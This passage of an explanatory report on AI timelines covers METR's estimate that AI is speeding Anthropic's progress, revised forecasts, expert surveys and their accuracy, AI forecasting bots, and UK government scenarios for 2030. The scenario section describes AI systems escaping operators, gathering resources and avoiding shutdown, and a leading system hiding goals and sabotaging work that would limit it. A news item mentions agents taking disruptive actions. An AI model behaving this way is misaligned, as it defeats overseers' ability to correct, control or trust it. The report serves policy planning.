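METR avoided some of these problems by measuring how fast a company's models improved instead of how many tasks its agents completed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

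The doubled pace that METR reported is a rounded figure. Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean earlier scores understated Anthropic's progress, or that Anthropic trains its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

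According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic's pace first rose because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning.

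The 80% figure is the weakest part of the case because Anthropic's redactions prevent most outsiders from checking it. METR's conclusion deserves some weight because METR saw the redacted evidence and had no payment at stake, but even METR calls its estimate substantially uncertain.

If AI really has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from training compute, which AI research does not increase, so algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra (2026) makes this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and puts the necessary speed-up at two to three times. The growth rates above give a similar figure. Fourfold compute growth and 3.5-fold efficiency growth amount to 3.8 doublings of effective compute a year, of which algorithms contribute 1.8. To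 double the total without faster compute growth, algorithms would have to contribute 5.6 doublings, about three times as many.

Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the two have equal weight and there is no more compute for experiments than there would have been anyway, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra guesses that researchers would now need to be about ten times as productive. Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about 12-fold.

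The agreement between the two figures is suggestive but not strong evidence, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up and the calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. If the overall pace has risen only 1.4-fold, algorithms would need to improve about 1.8 times as fast, which would take about 3.4 times as much labour before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. OpenAI's success rates seem to fit a 3.4-fold increase in labour better than a tenfold one, though Anthropic's agents may be better than OpenAI's or its researchers may use them differently.

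### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public forecasts based on computing power and automated AI research, and has revised them several times. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

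By the start of 2026, the group had a new model and was forecasting later dates. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2029. This milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the rapid advance the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, they expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further. They later raised their 65% estimate to about 75%.

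The forecasts then began to shorten. In April, Kokotajlo brought his median for the Automated Coder forward to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Because of METR's new measurements, he had cut his estimate of how long time horizons currently take to double from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one.

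That second change was a judgement, and it exposed a weakness in the method. Nobody knows how long an AI's time horizon must be before it can replace software engineers, or whether any finite horizon is enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added a forecast in August that starts from how much AI already speeds up engineers. If they work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the new forecast extrapolates how that gain doubles over time. The overall dates hardly changed with this forecast included.

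The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

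The group reversed its forecast mainly because of METR's results. It calculated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. METR's own figures give about 1.72, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. In August, the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up was also five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, even though progress on the scenario's other measures had been slower than predicted.

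The group then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
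| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Several of these dates depend on METR's estimates or Anthropic's data, so an error in either source would affect them together. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Lifland and colleagues also warn that self-reports may exaggerate the speed-up. On the other hand, most of the methods don't account for further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, which would bring the dates forward.

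The earliest date is probably the least reliable. The group got February 2027 by discarding every simulation that did not match a result that was very unlikely under its model. The few that remained had unusual settings. When the group also required simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later, because this implied slower growth in the months between the two results. A result this surprising may also mean that the model is wrong, and the group's preliminary search for the fault reached no firm conclusion.

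If METR's pooled figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth, and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. That would be a much smaller surprise and a weaker reason to abandon the forecasts made in August. The group deserves credit for being willing to revise its dates in both directions, but it moved them by a year or more because of one redacted assessment, which shows how little evidence there is on the most important cause.

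### How the causes could combine by 2031

Automated AI research could bring dangerous capabilities much sooner than the time-horizon trend suggests, and the chance is large enough to affect plans for 2027. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. However, METR looked only about a year ahead, and compute for experiments may become a bottleneck later. The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is plausible, but it depends too heavily on one company's data to be the central case.

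If compute growth slows in 2028 or 2029 while people still make the important research decisions, AI progress will probably slow with it. If AI can make those decisions by then, it could find more efficient algorithms fast enough to offset the slowdown, at least for a time. A pause in data centre construction would therefore be a good reason to expect slower progress only if AI had not already taken over most of the research.

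## What experts and forecasters predict, and how accurate they have been

Every model of AI progress depends on inputs that someone chose, and small changes to those inputs can shift its predicted dates by years. Survey respondents instead give a date or a probability directly. They can consider factors that no model includes, but they can also be biased or interpret the same question differently.

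### The main surveys and what they asked

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is three years old. It collected answers in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The final version appeared in a journal in October 2025, which makes the results look more recent than they are.

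The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to judge whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Their 1,714 answers, when combined, gave a 10% chance that it would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another question was about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 774 researchers who answered it gave a 50% chance by 2116.

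Respondents' forecast for when machines could do every job was 69 years later than their forecast for every task, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Respondents had to give dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they considered full automation, which may have made them think harder about the obstacles. Some may also have forecast when jobs would be automated rather than when they could be, despite the instructions.

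More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting contests. In April and May 2026 it asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

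- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when they would agree. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if the panel did agree, an even chance that it would do so by 2050. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with an even chance of agreement by 2047 if it happened.

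The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional. Multiplying it by the 80% chance they give the condition itself puts the overall chance by 2050 at about 40%. Interpolating between the experts' dates puts the overall chance at 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians from separate questions.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects a less demanding milestone much sooner. In November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). By this he means an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He expects full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

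| Who and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | About 40% by 2047 |
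| Shane Legg, November 2026 | An agent that does the mental tasks most people do | 65% before 2028 |

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Legg's forecast doesn't contradict the panel's, because an agent could match most people at everyday mental tasks long before it outperformed the best tenth of lawyers and engineers. Forecasts attributed to the same person can also use different definitions of AGI. Losey (2023), in *Shane Legg's Vision*, reported that Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and described AGI as equal to human intelligence in every respect. That definition is much more demanding than minimal AGI, though the wording may be Losey's rather than Legg's.

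How a question is asked can affect forecasts as much as the definition does. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which machine intelligence would have a given probability of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34 years. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

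The forum post *A major flaw* objected that one LEAP question made panellists choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no "none of these" option. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also revised its launch report after critics found an error involving a question about what the panel would later conclude. The AGI question has a similar form, so an expert who thinks AGI will exist in 2035, but expects colleagues to argue about it until 2040, should answer 2040.

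Differences in definition cannot explain all of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. LEAP's experts gave only about a 20% chance by 2039 to a milestone that requires no more skill. LEAP's conditions on cost and on the panel's agreement may explain part of the gap, as may the evidence that appeared between spring and November, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

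Experts also disagree about narrow questions. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematics problems carries a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed 277 experts, reports a median expert forecast of 60%, but a quarter of experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more. Across all LEAP questions, differences between experts accounted for about half the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

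Forecasters disagree partly because they interpret benchmark scores differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But two forecasters can expect the same scores and still give very different dates for its arrival. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how well benchmarks track progress towards AGI, so new benchmark results alone are unlikely to settle their argument.

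### How to score a probability

Forecasters usually score a probability with the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, compared with 0.30 for one who says 100%.

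The forecasting website Metaculus asked its professional forecasters and a set of AI bots about the bots' performance in one of its Quarterly Cups. The professionals gave the event a 0.7% chance and the bots gave it 81%. It happened, so the professionals' squared error was (0.007 − 1)², or 0.986, and the bots' was (0.81 − 1)², or 0.036. If it hadn't happened, the professionals' error would have been almost zero and the bots' 0.656.

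The professionals had given too much weight to the bots' early rankings of 277th and 299th. But the bots had not found those rankings and were simply optimistic about AI. A good score on one question can come from poor reasoning, so only averages over many questions are good evidence of skill.

Calibration is a separate test of forecasters, in which events they give a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' forecasts were well calibrated overall, but their probabilities were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. A government therefore can't assume that a platform's good overall record extends to its forecasts about dangerous AI.

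### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would perform on tests. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised an early forecasting contest in 2021. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports his results. Forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and it scored 50.3%. They were slightly too optimistic about making image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them. Steinhardt and Metaculus users made new forecasts for 2023 with the MATH surprise in mind, and these were much closer.

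The same thing happened in a larger tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
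|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. If these are probabilities of progress at least as fast as what happened, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions, because progress would be faster than it expected about half the time. Both groups were far below that. But the four questions all covered AI over the same three years, so they are not independent tests, and one unexpected advance in training could have produced all four surprises.

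Mathematics has produced the largest errors. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected that it would take 27 years, until 2050, before AI could solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. LEAP's forecast of a 60% chance by 2040 gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, although the event came only about 14 months after the survey. A forecast with a distant deadline can therefore score well despite a large error about timing.

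Specialists who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, and by early March her figure for METR's 50% time horizon already looked too low. She also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that this forecast seemed to have failed by the summer, though the case was more ambiguous than she first thought.

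LEAP's spring 2026 survey also asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours at the time. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was less than half an hour below the other two, with nearly eight months of the year left.

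Later models have probably passed all three. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon is about 40 hours, its 80% time horizon is probably four to eight hours, judging by the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts of how soon AI would change workplaces, by contrast, have often been too early. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, predicted that computers would replace radiologists by 2021, but they did not. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which follows news about such predictions, links to an August report that AI has changed radiologists' work but has not replaced them. It also links to a report that Meta abandoned a plan to cut some teams by 60% and rely on AI agents, some of which had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions".

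People can misjudge how AI affects their own work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, discusses a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may have gone, but the experiment is a reason to distrust forecasts based on how productive people feel. The report also cites Danish research that found AI had minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024.

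Some effects have appeared. The ledger lists a Stanford study that found entry-level employment down 19% in fields affected by AI. The ledger also follows famous, bold predictions, which are more likely than a random sample to have been too fast. The institute's 2022 tournament is a fairer sample, and its participants still overestimated technology that companies had to build and sell. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

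Forecasts of fast capability progress have also been wrong. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. Redwood Research's 2025 update lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, after the unusually fast progress its author had thought quite plausible for 2025 didn't happen.

Errors in forecasting capability and errors in forecasting adoption have different consequences for safety planning. Slow adoption by ordinary firms gives governments much more time to prepare for job losses, but it gives little protection against cyberattacks, because an attacker needs only one working system and doesn't need anyone's permission to use it.

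### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on questions that resolve within a few months. Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean that they did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question:

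| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better (p = 0.935, meaning that equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

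The choice of bots matters a great deal. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In spring, Metaculus used the bots that finished in the top ten, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). That may overstate the bots' accuracy, since a government would have to choose its bot before knowing the results. The questions were also short-range, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

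ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuous test, gives similar results. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer models.

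Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. The superforecasters' median and the leading AI system came closest. Their parity on these questions may be partly because both stayed close to the market price, so planners can learn little from it about questions without a market, which include most questions about dangerous capabilities.

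AI has improved at forecasting faster than some people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts that the writer Nate Silver predicted AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. Cowen was much closer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville explains that he thought in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but changed his mind within a year.

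For a government, the main advantage of AI forecasting systems is their lower cost. Officials could have them update probabilities for hundreds of indicators every day, which no panel of people could do. But nobody has shown that these systems can forecast AI progress five years ahead.

### Whether accuracy at one year lasts for five

The 2022 tournament offers the most direct test so far. Its organisers compared participants' accuracy on short-range questions with their estimates of long-term risks, such as extinction by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate, so short-range accuracy gives no reason to prefer either the higher or the lower risk estimates. This doesn't show that good short-range forecasters are bad at longer ranges, because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100.

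The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Until those results arrive, there will be little direct evidence of how accurate forecasts are over five to eight years.

The distant forecasts are also unstable. AI researchers' median date for machines matching or exceeding people at every task hardly moved for years, from 2061 in a 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also reported 2060, from a survey in late 2019. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, the median became 13 years earlier. Over the same year, respondents' dates for 32 specific tasks became only one year earlier on average. If respondents had based the long-range forecast on the short-range ones, the two should have moved by more similar amounts.

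LEAP's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon show how abruptly people can expect a trend to change beyond the first year. Experts expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by December, which is one doubling every seven months, the same rate as METR's original trend. But their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, which implies that growth would immediately slow to a doubling every 29 to 39 months. Superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown, to a doubling every 10 to 20 months.

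Some experts may have had reasons to expect slow progress, such as limits on computing power, but those limits would probably not slow progress in early 2027. It seems more likely that they habitually treat distant change as slow. Starting from Mythos Preview's task length of 3 hours 6 minutes, AI would reach eight-hour tasks around March 2027 even if task length doubled only every seven months.

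Combining forecasts improves accuracy over the short range. In the 2022 tournament, the group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, but it did not beat an algorithm that continued the current trend. A good panel's median is therefore useful for 2027, if planners allow for the fact that forecasters usually underestimate test results. For 2031, the range of credible forecasts is more useful than the median, and the fact that few forecasters predict an early date is not enough reason to discount it.

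### Which signals are reliable, and who gains from them

RAND rated six kinds of evidence about when AGI might arrive:

| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Computing power alone doesn't guarantee capability |
| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
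| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | Assumes that current methods and measures continue |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
| Economic effects | Low | No agreement on how fast AI will spread |

The ratings cover how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts. Even by those criteria, two of the high ratings seem generous. RAND itself points out that the companies investing most heavily also make many of the boldest predictions, so their spending is not independent confirmation. Firms may also spend because they fear falling behind a competitor. Surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, but they all respond to the same new systems and the same few charts. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but the forecasters had probably read much of the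 same evidence as the survey respondents.

Prediction markets have other limits when forecasting five years ahead. Traders must tie up their money until a question resolves, so few people trade on distant events, and a rich trader with a stake in AI could move the price. A market also needs a precise event to settle bets. That event is usually easier to reach than the milestone most people have in mind, so the market's dates look early.

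Laboratory staff have the best information, because they use models that outsiders haven't seen. They also gain from predictions of rapid progress, which attract investors and recruits. Murphy and colleagues found that nearly all of LEAP's forecasts were for far less progress than laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence implied. Some of those warnings can soon be tested. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027.

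Sceptics can have commercial interests too. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the institute's account of when its panel expected AI to overtake superforecasters, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Good Judgment may be right that the summary left out nuance in the full report, but its business depends on people paying for human forecasts. De Neufville, who now rates AI forecasters highly, works with a company that makes one.

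RAND recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. That makes sense for the people who write the questions and score the forecasts. Laboratory staff should still take part as forecasters, because they know the most about the next models. They should give probabilities for events that outsiders can check within a year.

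## The UK government's scenarios for AI in 2030

Forecasters disagree so widely about the years around 2030 that UK officials also plan with scenarios. GO-Science has written two sets, in 2023 and 2026. Departments across Whitehall have used the older set to test their policies, and GO-Science wants the whole government to use the newer one as its starting point. A mistake in the scenarios could therefore end up in many departments' plans. The newer set adds a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario but gives no separate account of 2031.

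### From 32 combinations to five stories

Officials wrote the first set of scenarios for the 2023 Bletchley summit but did not publish it until April 2025, as GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). They started with 27 important questions that were hard to answer and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI will be, who will own it and have access to it, how safe it will be, how widely people will use it, and how well countries will cooperate.

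They described two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty. At the low end of capability, AI would improve gradually and still only respond to requests under human supervision. At the high end, an early form of AGI would set its own goals and improve itself. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations.

To shorten the list, analysts compared each outcome with every outcome of the other four uncertainties and ruled out pairs that could not plausibly occur together. For example, if experts decided that unsafe AI could never become widely used, that would remove eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties could each still go either way. Ruling out the implausible pairs left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the work overall.

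The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so the number of scenarios of a given type doesn't indicate how likely that type is. Three of the five had capability scores of 4 or 5 out of 5, but that doesn't mean the experts saw a 60% chance of very advanced AI.

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios, made with AISI and DSIT. It kept the earlier method, updated the evidence and added job losses as a sixth uncertainty. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, where 1 and 5 are the most extreme outcomes officials consider plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI "substantially more capable" than the systems of mid-2026, so it describes much stronger AI than a 1 in the old set.

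### Three trajectories and five scenarios

The new scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability. In the table, a high security score means that AI mostly does what its operators intend and is hard for criminals to misuse.

| Capability trajectory | Scenario | Capability | Security | Main safety problem in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows: AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Cyberattacks are common, but defences generally keep pace |
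| Progress slows | Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Widely available models help attackers, and some systems escape control |
| Progress continues: AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Nobody can be sure that every country follows the agreed safety standards |
| Progress continues | Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Serious misuse persists, and people overrule AI less and less |
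| Progress takes off: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading AI system has hidden goals and controls critical systems |

AI is equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It outperforms experts at software engineering and cybersecurity, but people still set its goals and sometimes have to step in. The scenarios differ mainly in who has access to it. In Slow Burn, defenders use AI to find and fix weaknesses about as fast as attackers exploit them. In Open Frontier, open-weight models come close to the best closed ones, and attackers generally stay ahead. AI can run cyberattacks lasting weeks, and a few systems escape their operators, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Slower AI progress would therefore not be enough to keep people safe.

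If progress continues at its recent pace, AI in 2030 can complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. It also does much of the work of AI research, although shortages of computing power and good data limit the gains. Security is good in both scenarios on this trajectory. In Augmented Growth, a series of dangerous incidents has pushed developers to make their systems safer and allied countries to agree on standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, and open-weight models are about 18 months behind.

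In Take-Off, automated AI research speeds up progress until AI surpasses human experts in 2029. The leading system acquired goals during its training that its developers never intended. It hides these goals and secretly sabotages work that might limit its freedom. The incidents look isolated and the repairs seem to work, and the race with China gives the Americans a reason to dismiss the warnings.

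No scenario combines continued rapid progress with weak security, which is a serious gap for planning safety measures. Both scenarios in which progress continues have security scores of 4 or 5. Yet GO-Science's own evidence review concluded that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, and that AI will probably match people at skills such as hacking before anyone knows how to make it reliably follow its operators' intentions.

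The missing combination resembles 2026 more closely than either scenario in which progress continues. Capabilities are growing fast, AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested, and open-weight models are months behind closed ones rather than a year and a half. A department that tests its plans against the five scenarios will find fast progress combined with poor security only in Take-Off, where AI has already surpassed human experts.

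### What the 2023 scenarios got wrong

AI Disappoints, the scenario with the least capable AI in the 2023 set, was the first to fail. In it, AI still struggles with complex reasoning in 2030 and usually needs close supervision, and only a few organisations have managed to use even partly autonomous agents. The scenario depended on a crash in 2025, after companies delayed inaccurate products and investors lost patience. Instead, outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200% that year, according to the Government Office for Science. By February 2026, about two years after the report's date of January 2024, METR had measured a model that could complete 12-hour software tasks half the time.

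The most advanced scenario, Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, also had some of its timing wrong. In it, a company claims to have built AGI shortly before 2030, and one of the signs is that its system can work on the same task for days or weeks. In the scenario, this ability arrives together with "seemingly boundless generality". Agents already work for days at a time, years earlier than in the scenario, but they don't have that generality.

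AI Disrupts the Workforce assumed that a shortage of data centres in 2025 would push developers towards systems built for particular jobs, and that robots and self-driving vehicles would cause much of the disruption. Developers kept building general-purpose models instead, and businesses use them almost entirely for work on computers. In the 2026 version, office workers lose their jobs first.

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers overtook the large companies by linking narrow systems together. So far, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones. GO-Science dropped the scenario and moved some of its themes into Take-Off. Dropping it was reasonable because the story had not come true, but it was the only scenario with highly capable AI, open access and poor safety, so removing it helped create the gap in the new set.

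GO-Science was more accurate about the developments it expected in every scenario. It correctly predicted that frontier models would keep improving for the next few years and that a few companies would stay at or near the front.

### The slowest trajectory and the proofs of autumn 2026

On the slowest trajectory, which is the new lower limit, AI in 2030 supports scientific advances but remains "limited at producing novel insights". Within six months of publication, OpenAI's models had produced several mathematical results that are hard to reconcile with that description.

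In October they proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI describes the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

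Later that month, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize Problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

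According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in papers dated 4 December by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

The proof of the local smoothing conjecture would be called a novel insight if a person had produced it. The conjecture had stayed open for 35 years, although specialists had most of the same literature as the models. The committee's complaint about credit gives some support to the view that the models only recombined existing ideas, but human mathematicians also build on earlier work. In mathematics, AI progress has already exceeded the slowest trajectory, more than three years before 2030.

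GO-Science's descriptions support this. On the slowest trajectory, AI outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. GO-Science adds mathematics only if progress continues at its recent pace. On the slowest trajectory, AI can also complete software tasks that take a person days, and the best systems can probably already complete tasks that take about a working week.

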